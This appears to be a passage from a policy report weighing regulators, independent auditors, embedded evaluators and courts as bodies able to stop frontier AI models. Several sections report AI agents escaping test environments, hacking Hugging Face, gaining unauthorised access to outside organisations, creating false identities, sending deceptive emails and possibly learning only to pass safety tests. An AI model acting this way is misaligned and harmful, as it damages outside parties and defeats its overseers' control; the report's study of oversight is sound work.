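The Act has no approval step. A company may send its report and release the model on the same day, so the Commission has to assess the model after its release. The Commission's power to withdraw a model works reasonably well when customers use the model through the company's servers, but the Commission can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

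The summer's break-ins were the first test of these powers. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The two companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. This is good evidence for the argument about compulsion, because the documents the companies chose to share left the AI Office with questions. On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Formal cases could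 open in December, though Faisal notes that the decision may slip into January.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest whether the Act covers the hacks at all. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the agents broke out during tests. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents reached real organisations, although the companies had not meant them to. It could also cite the Act's duties on systemic risk, which cover risks that arise while a company develops a model. A company would find it harder to use the exemption for a model it was already selling.

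This dispute matters because, if the exemption covers a test that harms outsiders, the most powerful regulator in the table can do little until release. Oversight of the long period of training and internal use would stay mostly with the company's board.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is based on the idea that companies know more than officials do. It lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces this approach to an earlier report on AI policy in the state. Under the act, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's risks. It may not make materially false statements about either.

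The law also gives public officials some information about what happens before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

Incident reports are a limited safeguard. California gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that hacks another company and hurts nobody might fall outside the definition, unless it also deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The House draft counts any loss of control. Ziosi accepts that California still has to ensure that the government gets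 enough information about serious incidents.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. A company that publishes a poor framework and follows it has probably complied, so the law does little more than meet Lindberg's minimal test.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois has adopted a similar framework. If all three laws work as intended, the public will know much more about frontier models, but none of the three states will be able to stop a developer from releasing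 one.

### The voluntary federal review

The federal government can look at a model before release only if the company agrees. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration abandoned it after the industry complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order forbids agencies from requiring licenses or preclearance for AI products.

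The order also required agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, makes the final decision. Officials presented the resulting framework to the leading companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but someone familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to omit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

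During the review, a participating company must reportedly hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. This would restrict the company's internal use of the model for up to 30 days, which no other regime in the table requires. The restriction would come late, because the government wants models that are nearly ready for launch, and staff may have used them for months by then.

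The reviewers have no formal power to refuse a release, but a company might hesitate to go ahead if the NSA told it privately that a model was dangerous, particularly if the company sells to the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That may exaggerate its power, but a voluntary review could come to work that way. If officials use it like this, the public will have no published standard and no decision that anyone can appeal.

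### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving the government firmer powers, and none of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | Require regular audits of frontier developers; override state laws on AI development for three years | Still a draft; its sponsors turned parts of it into the FRONTIER Act |
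| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | Require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by a developer's size | Introduced on 23 July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Senator Mark Warner) | Create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release | Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a duty of care; let the government test models and block unsafe ones | Talks had stalled by 29 September |

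The House draft would require audits of the leading companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Licensed private verifiers would conduct the audits. The draft would also write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into law. Much of the center's listed work is research, voluntary guidelines and assessments that rely on the auditors' reports or on information that companies volunteer. The draft defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so rules on deployment would not cover a company's internal use of its models.

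The provision that drew the most opposition would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat. Their worry is understandable, because California's law is modest but in force, and a federal statute that displaced it could leave people with fewer forums in which to demand an explanation if the federal audits proved weak. The sponsors reply that one national standard would spare companies a patchwork of state rules. They then moved the audits and reporting duties into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its main requirements still include uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to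 set national rules for advanced AI*).

The Senate draft is the only one of the four that would give the government explicit power to block a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. Reuters reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The negotiators were Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; John Thune, the Republican majority leader; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government would have.

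Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks had reached a standstill. On the same day, 29 September, Trump signed the White House accord on self-policing, and Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), and a single objection is enough to block such a request, so the bill has not lost a vote on its merits.

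Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. The new members seem keener on regulation, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Trump said in September that existing law already gave officials adequate tools.

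### Expertise, delay and foreign rivals

Critics doubt that governments can find people able to judge a frontier model. The US Tech Force, a federal programme launched in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, had hired ten people by late May, according to Defense One. Companies also hire away the experts governments need. Of the people who worked on Ziosi's guide to carrying out SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, while a third joined the state office that receives the companies' incident reports.

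A regulator needs fewer experts than a company because it has to question a safety case rather than build a model. The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In its evaluations in July 2026, it caught the two companies' models taking 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. Governments can evidently build a competent testing team, but it is harder to say whether they can keep one as industry salaries rise. A regulator that relies on a company's staff to understand the technology may come to share their view of the risk, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing.

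The complaint about delay is better supported. ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) shows that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies on 1 August. More than four months later, it was still reading their replies. A board committee could have asked its questions far sooner. The Commission's defenders can fairly point out that its enforcement powers began only on 2 August and that a first case always takes longer. But at this pace, a company could release another model before the Commission decides whether to investigate the last one.

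Businesses worry about the opposite kind of delay, in which officials hold up a useful product. Officials have some reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notice a benefit they postponed. A fixed review period reduces the harm from delay, because companies can plan around 30 or 45 days, but it also limits how much reviewers can learn. Ziosi describes a related dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 collects evidence first and leaves stricter rules for later. That makes sense for harms that grow gradually, but it offers little protection if a catastrophe is the first strong evidence of the danger.

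A national regulator also cannot bind foreign rivals. American officials can restrain OpenAI and Google, but not the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models are close behind. If a regulator slowed American companies enough, the most capable models might come from companies it could not question.

Competition with China is a strong argument against a long unilateral halt, but a much weaker one against a review of a few weeks, because the best Chinese open-weight models still trail the best American closed ones by months. The leading companies are also mostly American, so a US regulator could hold them and their main rivals to the same rules. The EU can reach further by requiring companies from any country to follow its rules if they want to sell in its large market. Thune, who wants the United States to stay ahead, said that Congress could put guardrails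 around the gravest threats without harming that position.

### Secrecy

There are sensible reasons to keep part of a safety review secret. A published threshold for dangerous cyber capability might tell attackers which skills to look for, and companies could train their models to score just below it. Test results can also contain trade secrets, and companies would volunteer less information without a promise of confidentiality.

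These reasons may justify hiding particular tests and results, but they hardly justify hiding the whole framework. On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the federal framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually opposes regulation, and Public Citizen, which usually supports it. They accepted that officials might withhold some portions but wanted the standards, requirements and structure published. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the businesses it oversees. Smaller developers can't prepare for a test that nobody has described to them, and customers may prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

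Secrecy weakens the regulator's claim to speak for the people who bear the risk, because they can't tell whether officials asked about the risks that worry them or whether a company ignored the answer.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that can block dangerous models could also use that power to punish a company that displeases it. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows that this fear is realistic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then applied the designation, which allows officials to exclude a supplier from defence work, under laws that Congress wrote with sabotage and foreign interference in mind.

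The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

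The majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with safety regulation. A safety regulator would want a company to be able to restrict or correct a model after delivering it, but here the government treated much the same ability as grounds for exclusion. One part of the state might therefore require a company to keep control of its model while another requires the company to give up that control.

Supporters of regulation can reply that the Pentagon was acting as a customer in a dispute over terms. No AI regulator existed, and its absence did not protect Anthropic. An administration that wants to hurt a company can already use contracts, investigations and export rules. These points are true, but a power over releases would let it do more damage. The designation threatened Anthropic's defence business, whereas a blocked release would keep a model from every customer. An administration could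 also abuse the power to help a friendly company, by clearing its model quickly.

The rulings suggest how to limit the danger. In one case, a court identified retaliation because it could compare the government's stated reasons with its conduct. A company that failed a classified test would have much less evidence to show a judge. Published standards and written reasons would help, and so would giving the job to an agency that does not also buy the company's products. Trahan argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

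A company whose model is blocked must be able to appeal to the courts, but this protection is limited because judges tend to defer to the government on national security and cases can last for months. Congress would have to decide whether the block stays in place during the appeal. If it does, a vindictive official can do great damage before losing the case, but if it lapses, the regulator has no real power to stop a model. For a model that could cause irreversible harm, the block should probably stay in place, with a hearing within days and a requirement that the government produce its evidence.

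### The regulator's own forum

A regulator must also answer for its own decisions, including those about testing. In the British institute's evaluations, staff deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and the models then targeted real people. The institute reported what had happened and began building better controls, but a private laboratory in the same position would face questions from a regulator.

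The European Commission has the clearest set of forums. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines under the AI Act, and the European Parliament can question commissioners and, by a two-thirds vote, force the whole Commission to resign. Forcing a resignation is too drastic to use over one model, so routine questioning matters more. In California, voters elect the attorney general who enforces SB 53, and the state legislature can summon the officials who receive the companies' reports. From January 2027, the emergency office must also publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without identifying the companies. Outsiders will then be able to see how many reports arrive, but will find it hard to check how well officials handled any one of them.

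The federal review has the weakest arrangement. The NSA's director decides which models the review covers, and answers to the president and, mostly in private, to Congress's intelligence committees. Warner, vice chair of the Senate committee, can ask why the agency left out a particular model, but voters cannot learn whether he asked or what the director told him.

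## The case for independent auditors and panels

Outside specialists have no duty to a company's shareholders, unlike its directors, and do not answer to a president, unlike the NSA's director. They could also work inside several rival companies at once and report to more than one government.

Some independent auditors know the subject very well. METR, a nonprofit in California, specialises in testing frontier models and assessing their risks. Specialists can also work quickly. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that METR staff had started work inside the company, and on 5 November METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. By then the European Commission had spent three months on the summer's break-ins without opening a case. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Commission, because a body that can impose fines has to build a case that will survive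 in court.

The best argument for outside auditors is that they could help rivals trust each other. A company that holds back a model wants to know that its competitors are being equally careful, but they are unlikely to let its staff inspect them. They might admit a third party that inspects everyone, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed agreements with METR. Governments have a similar problem and have accepted more intrusive checks. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect missile sites, a precedent that *Who Can Say No?* cites. It is less certain that the Chinese government would see a Californian nonprofit like METR as neutral.

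There are five main designs, and they differ most in what happens when the specialists think a company should stop.

| Design | Who does the checking | Who could stop the company |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists who work in the company's offices | Only the company, though the evaluators can publish their objections |
| Industry standards body | A testing body shared by the leading companies | The body, if the law makes membership compulsory |
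| Graded audits | Auditors whose access increases with the grade | Only the company, unless a law, customer or insurer insists on an audit |
| Regulatory markets | Private verifiers with a government licence | The verifier or the government, depending on the law |
| In-house supervisor | A team inside the company with outside funding | The supervisor, for a short published list of actions |

### Evaluators inside the company

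Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised the first of these arrangements in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and that outsiders had to be able to verify any such commitment. He therefore committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its training methods produced models that behaved as intended. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

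Embedded evaluators could solve a problem that OpenAI's directors had in 2022, when they did not know there was anything to ask about. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators will be able to watch a model in training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to employees. An evaluator who does that every week has a better chance of hearing about an unapproved test than a director who reads board papers. Embedded evaluators can also see training and internal deployment, which most regulators see poorly or not at all.

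Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. METR came next, with a team of six who have desks and company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds SecureBio and requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

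The terms have improved quickly. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under the October arrangement Anthropic can still require redactions, but it no longer has a veto, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

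OpenAI has moved more cautiously, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. A company can narrow a voluntary promise in this way without formally breaking it.

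Both companies now want a law that would bind their competitors too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require embedded evaluators.

### A self-regulator for AI companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He wanted the testing of frontier models to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

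FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes rules for them, examines their firms and punishes misconduct with fines, suspensions or a permanent ban from the industry. Its members' fees pay for this. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

A body like this would suit frontier AI. People who understand the models could write the tests and revise them without waiting for Congress, and every member would face the same tests. The testers would also see several companies' models, so they could warn all members about a fault they found in one.

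But FINRA can ban a broker only because the law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. If AI companies formed a voluntary body, a member that disliked a verdict could resign and release its model anyway. Hassabis's body would need a statute to have similar power to stop a release, and even then a body under American law could not bind companies in China.

According to Rubio-Licht, Elon Musk suggested getting around the last problem by having the main American companies and a few of the top Chinese ones test one another's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. But they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find, and the company being tested would worry about what else they might learn.

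### Audit levels

"Independently audited" can describe reviews with very different levels of access. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report relied entirely on that report, and Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the review, call it "relatively lightweight". A few weeks later, METR staff were studying the company from the inside and could see far more.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale to show such differences. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it is trying to deceive them. Brundage has compared this level to the assurance countries would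 need before relying on a treaty. The higher levels depend partly on technical methods that nobody has developed yet.

A level on AVERI's scale describes how thorough an audit is, so a company could undergo the most demanding audit and fail it. AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself, and its scale gives nobody the power to stop a model. But a legislature, a bank or a foreign government could use the scale to require a particular level of audit without having to design the audit itself.

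Auditors also need standards to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results from behavioural tests of their models, but training may have taught the models only to pass those tests. Without established rules like those accountants use to check a company's books, AI auditors often have to decide what the rules should be.

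An independent auditor may apply the company's own standard. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law included an annual audit by an independent firm, but Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this audit would test whether a company had followed its own safety framework. California's law has the same weakness.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments create a market for regulation. The government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident. It would then license private regulators that could show their methods achieved that result. Each AI company would have to choose a licensed regulator, pay it and follow its rules. Officials would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

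This would let the government supervise frontier AI without employing all the experts itself. Private regulators could compete to invent better tests, and a regulator licensed in several countries could spare a company a separate review in each. The terms of the licence would determine who has stop authority. A government could let the private regulator block a release directly, or require it to report a failed model to officials, who would then decide. *Who Can Say No?* notes that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations lists regulatory markets among its options, and the House draft's licensed verifiers are a limited version of the idea.

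Companies could choose the most lenient regulator. Officials are supposed to prevent this by withdrawing lenient regulators' licences, but they need some expertise of their own to identify those regulators before an accident happens. Khan also doubts that building an industry of private assessors makes sense for roughly five frontier companies. A government-run assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale. Regulatory markets would look more attractive if dozens of companies were building frontier models.

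### A supervisor with the power to halt

 

The most demanding of the five designs comes from *Who Can Say No?*, by Rikard, Victor and Carl Rosenbacke and Martin McKee. They accept Amodei's comparison with banking but argue that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor whose decision it dislikes. The supervisor can ask questions, then issue warnings and orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and may publish a report, so they consider the evaluator an auditor rather than a supervisor.

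Their supervisor would be a team inside each company, with an employee's access and money from a pool to which all the companies contribute. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computation
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
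- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment

The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Of the five designs, only this one explicitly gives an outsider the authority to stop a training run.

The power would start as a contract clause, and a law would later make it permanent. The paper's precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members when rumours spread, published the results, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion hurt because a bank needed the other members. An AI company does not need its rivals in the same way, so it would lose less by leaving.

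The proposal could also fail quietly if exceptions to the supervisor's access grew to cover the important parts of the company, or if the companies set the thresholds so high that no model reached them. And a company that signed first would give up some control while its competitors kept theirs. The paper therefore recommends that, for now, companies only publish who holds each power, and it leaves the contract for later.

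### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook has already given outsiders binding power over some of its decisions. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg proposed an independent body to review the company's decisions about users' posts, and the resulting Oversight Board issued its first rulings in January 2021. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians.

Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Oversight Board, and added $150 million in 2022. It cannot take this money back, though it can decline to add more. Meta chose the first four co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members. The trustees formally appoint members and can remove one for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes.

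Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board picks a few dozen cases a year. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but may reject the recommendations.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the board's binding rulings and its recommendations. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. The board overruled Meta that June and also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta took down the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend him.

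By the Oversight Board's count in late 2025, Meta had implemented or was making progress on about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That is a good record for a body that cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, although the count gives minor clarifications the same weight as major policy changes.

The board's influence was weakest on a major decision. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board could not delay the changes, though it could still rule on individual posts under the new rules. It later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside the company's regular procedure.

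The board has also had trouble getting information from Facebook. When Facebook asked it to review the suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, the company did not mention cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The board learned how large the programme was after a leak to the Wall Street Journal, and said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

*Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel 2026) draws on the author's experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. Meta agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts but kept control of its policies. An AI company that copied this arrangement might accept binding rulings on individual chatbot answers while keeping every decision about training and release. To be useful, the arrangement would have to bind the company on a few major decisions, and the rulings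 would have to come before release.

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to learn from its experience. Its open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), addresses the people building AI. The board has an interest in the success of bodies like itself, but it has also spent five years trying to get a technology company to follow its advice, which few others have done.

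### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which lasted nine days. Google chose all eight members, who were to advise it on AI questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They were to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions, but they could not block a project.

Google employees objected almost at once to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,000 signed a petition for her removal. Critics also questioned the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. On 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met, saying it could not function as the company had wanted.

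A more careful selection of members might have avoided this particular dispute, but Google had also made the council easy to abolish. The council had no trust fund, fixed terms or outside body to protect it, so management could have closed it just as quickly for criticising a product. Meta's board has survived years of disagreement with the company partly because its money and appointments are harder to withdraw.

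### Giving the findings force

Most auditors and panels can inspect and warn, but cannot block a decision to train or deploy a model. METR, for example, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents while working at the company, but OpenAI decided what to do about them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wanted measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults.

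Defenders reply that publishing an audit can itself put pressure on a company. A damning report can alarm customers, staff and investors, especially now that Anthropic has public shareholders. If an auditor's findings contradict a company's safety report, California's attorney general also has a reason to investigate whether the company made a false statement. Nonbinding advice can matter too, as the votes of drug advisory committees often do.

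How well this works depends on what the auditor may publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That is better than no disclosure, but readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and outsiders lose the evidence that Cotra thinks they need to develop standards.

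Khan suggests that companies file complete copies of their safety reports confidentially with a regulator, and that someone other than the company rule on disputed redactions. The same arrangement would suit auditors' reports.

Insurance could give AI companies a financial reason to be audited. Brundage has suggested that insurers might require an audit before covering an AI company or its customers. Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent. It began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s with support from fire insurers. But those insurers could learn from thousands of fires, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The largest AI companies may also choose to go without insurance, and no policy could pay for the worst outcomes.

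Contracts can give audits more force. A bank or government department could refuse to buy a model without a satisfactory audit, which would cost the company sales but would not affect training or internal use. A cloud provider could in theory refuse to supply computing power for a training run that the auditor had not approved. But the big providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are poorly placed to do this because they all invest in frontier companies or compete with them. A contract giving a supervisor the power to halt a company's work would also be difficult to enforce, because someone would have to act within days if the company released the model anyway.

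Licensing would make outside verifiers much harder to ignore. If the law required a company to get a licensed verifier's approval before releasing a frontier model, a refusal would stop the release. The verifiers would keep their expertise and some of their speed, but their power would come from the state, which would create a risk of political interference.

The leading companies disagree about whether the state should have that power. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, a government agency would test each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the company could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. Eight days later, Khan notes, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

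## The case for courts and the public

A licensing system makes every company wait, including those whose models would have harmed nobody. Courts judge afterwards, so a company can build or release a model without a judge's permission and has to explain itself only when someone sues. Officials don't have to predict which models will be dangerous. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether the company took reasonable care, a standard that courts applied to cars long before legislatures wrote detailed rules for them.

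Courts can also obtain evidence that a company would rather keep private. Each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a delay when the committee's chair testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. They learned from another case that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes that figure from the state's complaint, which also alleges that OpenAI answered a September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A judge can order a company to produce what it withheld and hold it in contempt if it refuses.

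Victims can sue without first persuading an agency to act. Possible plaintiffs include customers whose data an attack exposed and shareholders whose company lost value, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. But victims may prefer not to sue. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026, had the most obvious claim. Instead of suing, its chief executive asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A business that works with AI developers every day has reasons to settle quietly, which would leave the public without an explanation of what happened.

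### Customers as the main forum

Adam Thierer, the critic of the federal review, argued more broadly against requiring permission in the book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Thierer wants governments to allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a strong case that the harm would be serious. Under this approach, customers do most of the judging. They can leave a company in minutes, faster than any court can penalize it, and millions of them will find faults that a small team of reviewers would miss.

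Customer pressure works well for faults that customers notice and dislike, such as wrong answers, but badly for a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, because the customers may be happy with it. Customers also can't judge a training run or internal deployment. The users who promised to leave OpenAI when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra were threatening to punish it for being cautious. Thierer's exception for serious harm covers many of the cases that worry people about frontier models, so the remaining dispute is about how strong the evidence must be before someone may intervene.

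### The live cases

Several plaintiffs have already sued AI companies, and a federal agency is investigating. None of the lawsuits has reached trial.

| Who is acting | Against whom | What they want | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Penalties and damages; a temporary ban on building new models without independent safeguards | Asked for the temporary ban on 28 September 2026 |
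| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | OpenAI | An order against unauthorised access to computers and unfair business practices | Sued on 29 September; OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Anthropic and OpenAI | Documents and testimony about possible breaches of consumer protection law | Demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October |
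| Four advocacy groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | A halt to further development | Sued on 12 November |
| California's attorney general | OpenAI | Court-ordered changes, surrender of profits and fines | Sued on 16 November; OpenAI says the suit singles it out |

Florida's case began on 1 June as a complaint about ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. The complaint has ten counts and names Altman personally (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state's September request goes much further. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the requested order, which would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. If the judge agreed, a state court would have a power over training that no American regulator holds. Florida would normally have to show that it was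 likely to win the case and that money could not repair the harm later. Catastrophic risk fits the second condition fairly well, but the first is hard to meet when the catastrophe has not happened. The judge would also probably have to appoint outside experts to assess whether the new safeguards were good enough.

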